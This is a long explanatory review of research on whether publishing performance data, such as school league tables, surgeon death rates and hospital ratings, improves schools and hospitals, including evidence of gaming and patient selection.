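From 1992 to 2001 the government published exam results for secondary schools in England and Wales. Newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with at least five good grades (A* to C) in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government, which disliked the "consumerist" approach to public services in England, announced that it would stop publishing the tables, while England continued to publish them.

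Schools in Wales kept the same exams and inspections. Local authorities still collected each school's results and discussed them with the school, and a Welsh government website still gave results for individual schools. Wales mainly lost the public comparison. Schools could publish their own results, but only 12 of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff gave their latest results on their websites or in their annual reports. The other five had worse results than the local average.

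In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones. They compared pupils who took GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with pupils who took them from 2004 to 2008, having chosen their courses after the announcement. Results improved in both countries, but more slowly in Wales.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
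| England | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 points |
| Wales | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 points |

*Share of pupils with at least five good GCSEs in the matched schools.*

After adjusting for pupils' earlier results, school funding and other differences, Burgess and colleagues estimated that ending the tables lowered results in Wales by 3.4 percentage points on this measure. They also estimated a loss of 1.92 grades across all of a pupil's GCSEs, equivalent to one grade lower in about two subjects. This is 0.23 standard deviations of school averages but only 0.09 standard deviations of pupils' scores, which vary much more. The 0.09 figure is the one to compare with the gain of 0.11 in the Pakistani villages.

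In the quarter of schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier scores, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs fell by 7.3 percentage points relative to England. In the top quarter it fell by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was similar when the researchers grouped schools by poverty or by league table position.

Burgess and colleagues found that ending the tables did no more harm where schools had more rivals nearby, which is evidence against the idea that the tables worked through the threat of parents choosing other schools. Most of the matched schools were also in rural areas where parents had little choice. Ending the tables did not clearly change how pupils of different abilities or family incomes were spread across schools.

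Because officials still had the results, Burgess and colleagues suggest that the tables had worked by "naming and shaming", which is the reputation route. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a policy brief based on a later article by Bevan and Wilson, takes the same view. The argument is by elimination, because the data cover exam results and school characteristics but not what head teachers felt.

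### Is England a fair comparison?

The comparison covers only two countries, so anything else that helped English schools or held back Welsh ones after 2001 would look like an effect of the tables. Matching similar schools doesn't solve this problem.

Burgess and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap. English primary schools had introduced a daily literacy hour in 1998, and the later GCSE pupils were the first to have experienced it. But the researchers adjusted for pupils' results at 14, so the literacy hour could explain the gap only if it sped up progress between 14 and 16. They also found no sudden movement of pupils into private schools or across the border.

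Vocational qualifications are a more serious concern. Both GCSE measures counted certain vocational courses as equivalent to GCSEs, and England introduced new versions of those courses in 2005, two years before Wales. The estimated loss in Wales roughly follows those dates. It was close to zero in 2004, peaked at 3.9 grades per pupil in 2006, and fell to 2.0 by 2008.

Burgess and colleagues reply that the courses were too small a part of pupils' results to matter much. In England in 2006, the courses supplied only 4.3% of total points for middle-ability pupils. A gap also remained in 2008, when both countries had the new courses. The courses may therefore have exaggerated the effect at its peak without accounting for all of it.

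Vocational courses could still have offered English schools a way to game the tables. Burgess and colleagues think gaming was not a major factor, because the total of pupils' grades, which newspapers didn't use for ranking, changed about as much as the published measure. This is good evidence that schools weren't just concentrating on pupils close to a grade C. But moving weaker pupils into vocational courses would have raised both measures, and the Welsh data didn't separate the types of qualification.

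Primary schools provide another check because neither country changed its policy on publishing their tables. England published them throughout the period and Wales never did. Welsh primary schools gained on English ones, so comparing secondary with primary schools makes the estimated harm from ending secondary tables in Wales much larger. However, some primary scores were teachers' own assessments, which the two countries checked differently, so this comparison adds little.

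### A worse grade in New York City

In autumn 2007 New York City began grading its schools from A to F, mostly on pupils' test scores and progress. Schools with a D or F had to draw up improvement plans, and the city could close them or dismiss their principals. In December it announced that it would close or phase out seven of the 42 schools with an F and two of the 87 with a D.

In *Short Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality*, Rockoff and Turner studied 985 elementary and middle schools, adjusting for the numerical scores behind each grade. Principals learned their schools' grades in late September, and the public saw them in early November. Pupils took English tests in January and mathematics tests in March.

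Even in that short time, an F raised a school's mathematics scores by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with a C, and a D raised them by about 0.05. An F also raised English scores by about 0.05 compared with a D. Pupils at F schools couldn't use the city's special transfer scheme until the following summer, and the grades didn't affect how many pupils changed schools mid-year, so the gains came from within schools.

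The schools had little time to hire staff or rearrange the timetable, and Rockoff and Turner found no change in teacher absences or in the range of courses. But teaching methods did seem to change. Older pupils at schools with low grades reported doing fewer essays and projects and less group and hands-on work. This could be an example of the multitask problem.

Parents nevertheless became more satisfied with these schools. They might have exaggerated to protect the school, since the survey counted towards its next grade. But satisfaction also rose among parents whose children were in their last year there, who had less reason to exaggerate. Rockoff and Turner suggest that more direct teaching of basic skills may suit weaker pupils, even if the pupils don't like it.

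### What Florida's failing schools changed

Florida began grading schools in 1999. A school with an F had to report regularly to the state and accept inspections, and it received help, such as reading coaches. If it got a second F within four years, its pupils could move to a better public school or use a voucher to pay for a private one.

The number of schools with an F fell from 70 in 1999 to four in 2000 and none in 2001. This does not necessarily show a broad improvement, because a school got an F only if it failed in reading, writing and mathematics, and it could avoid one by improving in writing alone, where scores were easier to raise. In 2002 the state changed the formula and announced the details only when pupils were already taking the tests, and 60 schools received an F that year.

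Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues (2007), in *Feeling the Florida Heat?*, studied 35 Florida elementary schools that received an F under a new grading formula. Under the old formula, 28 of them would have received a D, so the researchers could compare schools that had been performing about equally well but now had different grades. Relative to other schools, fifth-graders at the F schools gained 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in mathematics on the state test, compared with the previous year's pupils at the same schools.

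The researchers surveyed principals across the state before the new grades came out and again two years later, and more than 70% replied each time. Schools with an F did more for low-performing pupils than similar schools without one, for example by requiring tutoring or making them repeat a year. They also added teaching time, for example through summer school and after-school tutoring.

Schools graded F became about 25 percentage points more likely to use block scheduling, which replaces many short lessons with fewer long ones. Their teachers got about two more hours a week to prepare and plan together, although the margin of error is wide. Principals reported somewhat less control over their schools, as one would expect under closer state oversight.

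To see how much of the gains these changes could explain, Rouse and colleagues adjusted for them, and the estimated effect of an F on pupils' later state test scores shrank by 15% in reading and 38% in mathematics. This suggests that schools had altered their teaching and not just found ways to raise the grade. It doesn't prove that the changes caused the gains, since schools that changed more may also have had more energetic staff.

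### Stigma and sanctions

Schools graded F faced both public embarrassment and formal penalties, so neither study could measure the two effects separately. Some of their results suggest that penalties mattered. When Rockoff and Turner left out the nine New York schools that already knew they would close, the estimated gains rose slightly. Those schools had the stigma of a bad grade but little to gain by improving. However, nine schools are too few to settle the question.

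Rouse and colleagues found that mathematics scores at Florida schools rose after a first F grade, and by a further 0.24 standard deviations after a repeated F. Pupils at schools with a repeated F had become eligible for vouchers. But there were only six such elementary schools, and they also had stricter reporting duties.

Vouchers may not have been the main threat. Only 5% to 10% of newly eligible pupils used the scheme, and Florida's Supreme Court ended the private school vouchers in January 2006. *What triggers school improvement* (2023) found that the threat of sanctions improved schools at least as much after the ruling as before. It suggests the main pressure came from pupils' right to transfer to a better public school, even in another district. However, stigma and state oversight also remained after the ruling, so they could also explain the improvement.

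Fear of dismissal is a plausible motive in New York, where 17% of principals at F schools that stayed open didn't return in 2008, compared with 9% at schools with a C or better. For Florida, Rouse and colleagues cite research by Chiang that found no such increase in turnover after an F. They also cite interviews by Goldhaber and Hannaway in which principals and teachers described the grade as a social stigma.

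Across US states, Hanushek and Raymond found that accountability systems significantly raised test scores only when poor performance had direct consequences. The Welsh result suggests that publicity can matter even when officials' powers stay the same. But league tables in England still had financial consequences, because schools are funded per pupil and lose money when they lose pupils.

### Rankings for officials in Tanzania

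Tanzania provides a better test of the effect of publishing results without financial penalties. In 2013, as part of a reform called Big Results Now in Education, the government began publishing each primary school's average score in the leaving exam and its national and district ranks. Until then, schools and district officials had received only a list of the pupils who passed.

Cilliers, Mbiti and Zeitlin (2020), in *Can Public Rankings Improve School Performance?*, show that the rankings reached officials and head teachers much more than parents. In a 2016 survey, almost 75% of head teachers could estimate their school's district rank. Only 22% of school management committee chairs could, though they were probably among the best-informed parents. District education officers supervised the schools and could move staff and resources between them. More than 90% of the officers who received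 the rankings met with head teachers to discuss them.

Marks differed so much between districts that a school with an average of 111 out of 250 could be in the bottom 5% of one district and the top 5% of another. The researchers could therefore compare schools with the same marks but different local ranks, before and after the government published the rankings. The comparison with earlier years also accounted for schools' tendency to recover after an unlucky year.

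Schools in the bottom tenth of their district improved by about 0.20 standard deviations of school averages relative to those in the middle. Their pass rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, from a base of about 16%, and about two more pupils passed at each school. If the rankings also changed schools in the middle, this comparison would miss that part of the effect.

But about two fewer pupils per school sat the exam, from an average class of 48, and enrolment in the final year fell by a similar amount. Cilliers and colleagues found no sign that these pupils had moved to better-ranked schools. If schools had held them back, enrolment in lower years would have risen, but there was no significant rise. Some pupils seem to have left school before the exam, which determines who can go on to secondary education.

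Excluding weak pupils explains little of the rise in the pass rate. If about 7.6 of the 48 pupils would have passed anyway, removing two who would have failed raises the pass rate only from 15.8% to 16.5%, and it can't increase the number who pass. Excluding pupils was still a serious harm, because for each extra pupil who passed, roughly one other pupil never took the exam.

It is unclear how the schools achieved the gains. The researchers found no evidence of extra teachers, textbooks, grants or inspections, and teachers did not attend more often or teach for longer. Cilliers and colleagues credit pressure from above and concern for reputation within the education system. Feedback is another possible explanation, since head teachers were learning for the first time how their schools compared. Few parents knew about the rankings, so parents' complaints and the threat of losing pupils are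 unlikely explanations.

### New information in Brazil, an extra signal in Chile

Andrabi and colleagues summarise studies in Brazil and Chile that also used thresholds, but there the threshold determined what the public learned about a school. In Brazil, Camargo and colleagues compared schools that just met the threshold for having their information made public with schools that just missed it. Private schools with low initial scores improved a lot, and those with high initial scores improved less, much as in the Pakistan experiment.

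In Chile, parents could already see extensive test results for every school. Mizala and Urquiola studied an additional label that identified some schools as good performers, and found that it had little effect on enrolment or fees. This suggests that another label adds little where parents already have the scores, but it doesn't show that publishing the scores had no effect. Cilliers and colleagues point out that the study didn't look at test scores, so it can't show whether schools with or without the label taught better.

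### How schools game their scores

The fall in exam candidates in Tanzania shows that schools may game a ranking even when no money depends on it. Most of the other evidence comes from American systems with stronger penalties. Rouse and colleagues review several studies:

- Jacob and Levitt found that teachers were more likely to cheat when they were under more pressure over their pupils' results.
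- Figlio and Getzler found signs that schools reclassified low-achieving pupils as having disabilities, so that their scores wouldn't count. Chakrabarti looked for the same response and did not find it.
- Figlio found that schools changed which pupils they suspended around test time, apparently to keep some of them out of the tests.
- Figlio and Winicki found that schools in Virginia seemed to change their lunch menus on test days to help pupils do better.

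Researchers therefore look for signs of gaming before they treat a gain as real. In New York, Rockoff and Turner found no link between a school's grade and the share of pupils it tested. But federal law already required schools to test at least 95% of pupils in each of several groups, so schools could exclude few pupils. In Florida, F schools tested the same share of pupils as D schools. Pupils at F schools were about three percentage points more likely to leave, but those who left had earlier scores similar to those of pupils who stayed.

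A second test that doesn't affect the school's grade is a stronger check. If a school has only coached pupils for the official test, or helped them cheat on it, their scores on the second test shouldn't rise. Florida's pupils took both the state test and a national test that didn't count towards their schools' grades.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, state test | +0.14 | +0.09 |
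| Reading, national test | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics, state test | +0.21 | +0.12 |
| Mathematics, national test | +0.12 | +0.08 |

*Gains at schools that received an F in 2002, in standard deviations, relative to other schools and the previous year's pupils. By the third year the pupils were in middle school.*

In the first year, gains on the national test were a little over half as large as those on the state test, so part of the improvement was probably specific to the state test. Two years later, the results on the two tests were closer, especially in reading. Some of the learning evidently lasted after pupils left the schools graded F.

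Figlio and Rouse found less encouraging results in an earlier study of Florida, *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?* They examined the first year of the reform, when the state was claiming large improvements, and concluded that other factors might explain much of the apparent effect. Reading scores rose slightly on the official test and much less on a lower-stakes one.

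## Surgeons, hospitals and nursing homes: evidence from existing reporting schemes

Heart surgeons can lower their published death rates by declining to operate on the patients most likely to die. Researchers have therefore argued for decades about whether publishing death rates made heart surgery better or only changed who received it. Most of the evidence concerns bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery in the heart.

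### The fall in deaths in New York

Between 1989 and 1992, New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues calculated this from the records of more than 57,000 patients at the state's 30 bypass hospitals. In their review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) call this study one of the most influential in the field and note that providers in the best, middle and worst thirds all improved. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because the best providers would then tend to get worse.

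Publicity can't have caused the whole fall in New York's deaths after bypass surgery. The state began collecting the data in 1989, but it didn't release hospitals' results until December 1990 or surgeons' results until 1992. Deaths were also falling elsewhere. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a comparison by Peterson and colleagues of older New Yorkers with similar patients across the country. Mortality fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide. Matching the national fall would have given New York more than half of its improvement. Its death rate ended up about 17% lower than if it had only matched that fall (0.67 ÷ 0.81 = 0.83).

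Other comparisons give mixed results. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York's figures with those of Massachusetts, which had no statewide outcome reporting, and northern New England, where hospitals shared data through a regional group. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan) later followed several US regions from 1994 to 1999. New Jersey was the only one to start a programme in those years, and the only one where risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly.

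Results from Cleveland were less encouraging. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reports that mortality fell no faster in Cleveland under a local reporting scheme than in the rest of Ohio. A separate study of six conditions in Cleveland found that hospitals identified as having unusual death rates didn't change significantly more or less than the others.

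Chassin reports that New York's data prompted many hospitals to improve their heart surgery programmes. Besides publishing the data, the state's health department took guidance from a cardiac advisory committee, checked the data and used them in wider work to improve care, as University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* describes. New York's record therefore reflects feedback and oversight as well as publicity.

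### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

Surgeons can lower their patients' death rate without getting better at surgery, by turning away sicker people. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and 20 sicker ones, who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon replaces ten of the sicker patients with healthier ones, it falls to 2.8%.

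Risk adjustment corrects for this only if it captures why some patients are sicker than others, and a surgeon may know things about a patient that the database doesn't record. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even when the adjustment is right on average. Weak surgeons may do nearly as well as good ones on healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy patients hides the difference. Results for very sick patients are also less predictable, and a surgeon may fear the damage from a few unlucky deaths more than they value the benefit of a few unexpected survivals.

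Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published death rates after bypass surgery, with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They used records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Earlier studies had mostly followed patients who had surgery, a group that changes if surgeons become choosier about whom they operate on. Dranove and colleagues also followed 1.77 million elderly people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation, since reports on surgery shouldn't affect who has a heart attack.

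The cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year served as a measure of earlier illness. Among bypass patients in the two reporting states, this cost fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart attack patients, so surgeons were operating on healthier people even though the population hadn't become healthier.

The effects on treatment and health differed between heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before and those who hadn't.

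| | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.4 | +0.4 |

*Estimated effects of the report cards within a year of a heart attack, in percentage points. "Sicker" means admitted to hospital in the previous year. Angioplasty opens a blocked artery from inside, usually with a small balloon.*

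Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly less heart failure, while sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and more heart failure. The differences in deaths could be due to chance. But when Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's reports took effect in 1993, after the state had named surgeons, deaths among sicker patients rose by a statistically significant 0.8 points. Hospital spending rose in both groups. The researchers concluded that the reports had left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

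They also repeated the analysis using only patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done. In that group, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. The same data therefore appear to show a benefit when only surgery patients are counted, but harm when the analysis includes people who might have needed surgery.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The main findings hold up reasonably well when Dranove and colleagues change the comparison. When they compared New York and Pennsylvania with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass surgery rose by about one point among healthier patients and fell by about one point among sicker ones. Heart failure still rose among the sicker patients, although the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant. The rise in heart failure also remained when they allowed for an existing trend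 in New York and Pennsylvania.

The size of the harm is harder to explain. In the main estimates, the share of sicker patients having angioplasty fell by 1.5 percentage points and the share having bypass surgery hardly changed, yet the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2 points. Even if every lost angioplasty had led to a readmission, some of the increase would remain unexplained. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays also did harm, since fewer patients had these treatments within a day, and that hospitals probably changed their care in ways the data don't show. That is possible, but only two states had reporting, so something else that happened there could also have contributed.

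Surgeons' accounts support the idea that they avoided high-risk patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the reports, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Kolstad warns that doctors' answers might partly express opposition to the reports, which were highly contentious.

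A different survey question gives more convincing evidence because it compares two operations with the same risk. Leivaditis and colleagues report that 66% of New York heart surgeons were less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair.

Some states later excluded heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, from the published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors then became less reluctant to treat them. This suggests that the design of a report affects how much selection it causes. Dranove and colleagues had proposed a broader change: reporting on everyone with an illness, not only those who had a particular operation. A hospital couldn't then improve its score by withholding the operation.

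Their study covers at most the first four years of reporting. They acknowledge that the benefits might take longer to appear, as some surgeons improve their skills and others stop doing bypass operations.

### Profit or professional standing?

Kolstad studied a later period in Pennsylvania, using records of 89,406 bypass operations. The average surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate fell from 3.42% in 1994–95 to 2% in 2003. The state released its first widely available report in May 1998, and Kolstad's main estimates compare surgeons' results before that report with the same surgeons' results in 2000.

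To measure the profit incentive, Kolstad first estimated how patients chose among local surgeons. The estimates accounted for distance, surgeons' death rates, the published ratings and referring doctors' tendency to send sicker patients to particular surgeons. Kolstad then used the estimates to calculate how many patients each surgeon could expect with and without the report if the surgeon's quality stayed the same.

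The average effect was close to zero, but the expected effects on individual surgeons were larger. Those who stood to lose patients could expect to lose 1.3 per quarter, and those who stood to gain could expect 2.5 more, compared with an average of 30 operations. Each extra operation earned the surgeon and hospital a combined profit of about $6,900.

Kolstad then needed information that was new to surgeons but didn't affect demand. Surgeons know how many of their patients die, but may not know how many an average colleague would have lost. Suppose a surgeon loses 3 of 100 patients, and an average surgeon would have lost 2 of the same 100. If the state average is 3%, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 4.5% (3 ÷ 2 × 3%). Kolstad treated the gap between the surgeon's raw and risk-adjusted rates, here 1.5 points, as the new information.

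A New York hospital already reviewed its own cases carefully, but it learned from the state's report that its patients were less ill than it had thought, so its death rate was worse than it looked. The staff investigated and changed their practice, and risk-adjusted mortality fell.

In Pennsylvania, surgeons who learned that they were doing much worse than they had thought improved by about 0.6 percentage points more than those who learned little. Larger expected changes in demand also led to larger improvements, but the effect was small. Kolstad used these estimates to predict how much each incentive alone would reduce mortality.

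| | Predicted fall in death rate (percentage points) | Extra fall due to the report |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.07 | |
| Profit incentive only | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| News about performance only | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Profit incentives therefore lowered mortality by about 3% of its starting level, and the news about performance lowered it by about 13%. Mortality among these surgeons' patients actually fell by 0.72 percentage points, so the model accounts for most of the fall.

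### What the Pennsylvania estimate assumes

The split is valid only if patients ignore the information that Kolstad treats as new to surgeons. Kolstad checked this and found that surgeons with large gaps gained or lost about as many patients as those with small gaps. Surgeons who improved more also didn't attract significantly more patients by 2003, which makes it less likely that they were improving to win future business.

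It also matters whether the information surgeons received in 1998 was new to them. Pennsylvania published earlier reports between 1992 and 1995. Kolstad sets them aside because experts said they weren't widely distributed, whereas Dranove and colleagues assume that the state's reports could affect decisions from 1993. If surgeons did read the earlier reports, they learned less in 1998 than Kolstad supposes.

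Chance is a more serious problem. If the surgeon in the example had been unlucky and lost 4 patients, the risk-adjusted rate would have been 6%, and the gap would have grown from 1.5 to 2 points. The surgeon's next results would then probably look better, because such bad luck is unlikely to recur. To address this, Kolstad adjusts for each surgeon's initial risk-adjusted death rate, which reduces the estimated improvement among surgeons with the worst news from about 2.5 points to 0.6. The remaining effect is still large, but the estimate depends heavily on separating skill from luck.

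The study also leaves out surgeons who stopped operating in the state between the two periods, and the best and worst performers were the most likely to stop. If the reports drove weak surgeons out, patients would have benefited, but neither part of the split includes that benefit.

Kolstad's "intrinsic" response includes concern about ranking among peers, and the data fit that interpretation. Surgeons improved more when their results were further from those of the best or the worst surgeon at their own hospital. But everyone received the information in a public report, so we can't tell from the study whether surgeons would have responded as strongly to a private letter. Pressure from hospital managers could also explain part of the effect.

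Kolstad also tested for patient selection, using illnesses that the state recorded but didn't include in its risk adjustment. Surgeons who received the worst news reduced the share of their patients with at least one of these illnesses by 12% to 26%. But the illnesses had little effect on the risk of dying, so Kolstad estimates that patient selection explains at most about 5% of those surgeons' improvement.

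This answers only part of the concern that Dranove and colleagues raised. Kolstad's data cover people who had surgery, so they can't show what happened to patients whom surgeons turned away. Surgeons could have become better at operating while some very sick patients lost the chance of an operation.

### Where patients went

Few patients seem to have changed hospitals because of these reports. Dor, Encinosa and Carey (2016), in *Do Good Reports Mean Higher Prices?*, cite one study that found little effect on patients' choices in New York and another that found no significant effect on patient numbers at Pennsylvania hospitals. Another New York study found that choosing a hospital with a good reported record didn't lower a patient's risk of dying after a coronary procedure.

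Patients can move between hospitals in useful ways even when market shares change little. Dranove and colleagues found that heart attack patients at teaching hospitals in the two reporting states became sicker on average, relative to patients at other hospitals. If teaching hospitals provide better care, the patients with most to gain were reaching them more often. Counting each hospital's patients would miss this benefit of the selection route, which in this case didn't prevent worse results for sicker patients overall.

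It isn't always better for more patients to change hospitals, especially in an emergency. South Korea published ratings of hospitals' heart attack care, and patients there can go to almost any hospital. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction on the choice of hospital*, surveyed 494 people and found that 61% knew little or nothing about the government's ratings.

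At first, 63% of respondents said they would go to the nearest hospital for a heart attack, and 10% chose one with a good rating. After the researchers explained the ratings and the need for immediate treatment, 58% chose the nearest hospital and 20% chose one with a good rating. Kim and colleagues worry that people may travel past a nearby hospital when delay is dangerous. The respondents were recruited through friends and relatives and answered a hypothetical question, so we can't tell from the survey how many patients would really do this.

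### Hospital Compare and the price of a good rating

Hospital Compare, a US government website launched in 2005, extended public reporting to hospitals across the country. It began with process measures, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival, and added ratings based on death rates in 2008. According to Dor and colleagues, a 2012 study by Ryan and colleagues found that requiring hospitals to report the process measures didn't reduce deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia within 30 days and had only a minimal effect on deaths from heart failure.

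This study is weaker evidence for public reporting than the New York figures, but it concerns reports on treatments, such as aspirin, rather than death rates. A hospital can give more patients aspirin without changing the many other things that affect survival. The study covers the period before Hospital Compare published death rates, so it doesn't show how hospitals responded to them.

Dor and colleagues looked for an effect on prices instead. Most patients with private insurance don't pay the full cost of an operation, but their insurers negotiate prices with hospitals and have reason to read the ratings. The researchers used insurance claims for bypass surgery and angioplasty from 2005 to 2010 to compare states where Hospital Compare was the first such report with six states that already had their own.

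Prices came under downward pressure where the ratings were new, but higher prices at hospitals rated above average offset this. In the Pakistani villages, by contrast, good schools already charged more before the report cards and then cut their fees most. An earlier study of US heart surgery had found no statistically significant link between prices and death rates, so the ratings may have created a reward for quality that hadn't existed before.

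A hospital can have a financial reason to improve even if no patients switch hospitals, because insurers may pay more for good results. Kolstad's estimate of the profit incentive assumes fixed prices, which is reasonable for Medicare but not for private insurance. If insurers in Pennsylvania did pay more, some of the response that Kolstad calls intrinsic could have been financial.

### German hospitals move towards the average

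German hospitals have had to report on their quality for about two decades, and the government doesn't link their pay to the results. In *Public Reporting Of Hospital Quality Measures Has Not Led To Overall Quality Improvement*, Bayindir and Schreyögg (2023) studied these hospitals to examine reporting without a direct financial reward. Their measures covered several kinds of care, including hip and knee surgery and childbirth.

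According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, one study used data from 2012 to 2019 to follow hospitals rated low, average or high from one year to the next. Many low-rated and high-rated hospitals became average, and the low-rated ones were more likely to do so. Improvement wasn't significantly associated with having more patients, and staff shortages caused by rising demand didn't explain why good hospitals got worse.

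The blog suggests that the ratings can improve hospitals but warns that some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, a possibility that deserves more weight. Suppose all hospitals are equally good, and chance gives 10% of them a low rating each year, 10% a high one and the rest an average one. The next year, 80% of both the low-rated and the high-rated hospitals would be rated average, with no change in care.

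Low-rated hospitals changed rating more often than high-rated ones. This could mean that a bad rating prompts improvement, or that low ratings depended more on luck. Either way, the gains at weak hospitals didn't raise overall quality.

### Scores that nursing homes report themselves

Many of the outcomes published for nursing homes, unlike those for heart surgery, depend on what staff record about their own residents. Staff have to judge how much pain a resident is in, whereas a patient's death is hard to misreport. Suppose a home has 100 residents and records 25 as being in pain. If staff stop recording mild pain in five of those 25, the published figure falls to 20% although nobody feels any better. A researcher who relied on the home's figures would count this as an improvement in the home's care.

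Werner and colleagues found signs that nursing homes understated new patients' pain in their records, which may account for some of the apparent improvement on Nursing Home Compare.

Researchers also found sorting of patients among nursing homes, which can hide real improvement. The published scores alone don't show whether sorting or improvement has the larger effect. Researchers can use inspections or hospital records instead of a home's own reports, but they still need to adjust for which patients each home admits.

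### Hospitals that choose to publish

Reporting was compulsory in most of these schemes. When publication is voluntary, the hospitals that take part may already perform better than those that don't, as a recent study of US stroke care shows. Get With The Guidelines–Stroke is a quality improvement programme and patient registry run by the American Heart Association. In August 2019 it invited its hospitals to publish their results on seven process measures, such as giving clot-dissolving drugs in time.

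*Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes in the Get With The Guidelines–Stroke Registry* (Mullen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 501,763 patients treated at 2,423 hospitals in 2021. About 65% of the hospitals had agreed to publish their results. Participation had more than doubled after US News & World Report announced that it would give participating hospitals credit in its rankings. At least some hospitals therefore seem to have published partly to improve their position in those rankings.

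Hospitals with good records were more likely to take part. Of those that had earned the programme's gold award in 2018, before public reporting began, 80% published their results, compared with 42% of those with no award. Voluntary disclosure had therefore not led every hospital to publish, and those that didn't included 254 gold-award hospitals. A patient comparing only the published scores could reject a hospital for being below average when it was better than many that hadn't published.

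At the hospitals that published, 95.2% of patients received all the recommended care they were eligible for, compared with 92.3% at the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and hospitals' size, type and location. But they didn't adjust for the earlier quality awards, so much of the gap may have existed before publication.

Patients' outcomes were broadly similar. In the main analysis, patients at publishing hospitals were slightly more likely to walk independently when they left, but also slightly more likely to die in hospital or be discharged to end-of-life care. Neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients at the same hospital.

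Mullen and colleagues don't claim that publication caused the better care. They point out that most of the seven measures weren't expected to affect the outcomes studied, and that all the hospitals already had to report deaths and readmissions to the government. Scores were also already so high that publication could have improved the measured care only slightly. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to follow hospitals from before they joined the scheme and compare their progress with that of similar hospitals that stayed out.

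## How scores reach the people who can act: reviews, surveys and interviews

Four systematic reviews have looked for an overall pattern in the health care studies. They disagree about how much publication changes providers, partly because they accepted different kinds of study. AHRQ's *Public Reporting as a Quality Improvement Strategy* (2012) accepted the widest range, including interviews and surveys. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, applied the strictest rules in *Can the public release of performance data in health care influence the behaviour of consumers* (2018). *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* covered only clinical results, such as deaths. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) separated users' responses from providers'.

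| Review | Studies | Users' choices | Changes by providers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHRQ | 97 quantitative, 101 qualitative | Almost all studies found weak evidence of an effect or none | Providers start improvement work, and published measures improve | Moderate for most outcomes |
| Cochrane | 12: 5 trials (4 randomised), 6 time series, 1 controlled before-and-after | May change little or not at all | Performance may change little or not at all; some patient outcomes may improve slightly | Low |
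| *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* | 27, almost all observational | Not assessed | 14 studies positive, 9 no clear effect, 3 mixed, 1 negative | Low |
| Prang and colleagues | 45: 9 experimental, 36 observational | 5 of 10 studies positive | 15 of 21 studies positive | Moderate |

Totten, Wagner and colleagues (2012), in *Closing the quality gap*, present the same review as AHRQ, so theirs doesn't count as a fifth.

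### Why Cochrane is more cautious

Cochrane accepted trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and interrupted time series, which track a measure repeatedly to see whether its trend shifts after publication. Each study also had to report on users' choices or on changes in care. A study showing only that a hospital's death rate fell in the year after its scores came out would not qualify.

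Only 12 studies met the review's inclusion criteria, and its finding of "little or no difference" in provider performance rests on a single study of 82 providers. That is too little evidence to tell whether publication affects performance. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was inadequate to guide policy directly.

The 2016 meta-analysis included many of the studies that Cochrane's rules exclude. Fourteen of its 27 studies compared the same facilities before and after reporting began. It pooled ten studies and found that deaths were 15% lower with public reporting (a ratio of 0.85). But bypass deaths fell 19% nationally around the time New York began reporting, so a before-and-after study of a typical state that published nothing would have found a ratio of 0.81.

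The four pooled studies that compared different facilities over the same period found a smaller reduction, 9%, although chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of study. Results also varied widely. The review's measure of inconsistency, I², was 99.1%, which means that chance accounted for almost none of the variation between studies. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one scheme will do.

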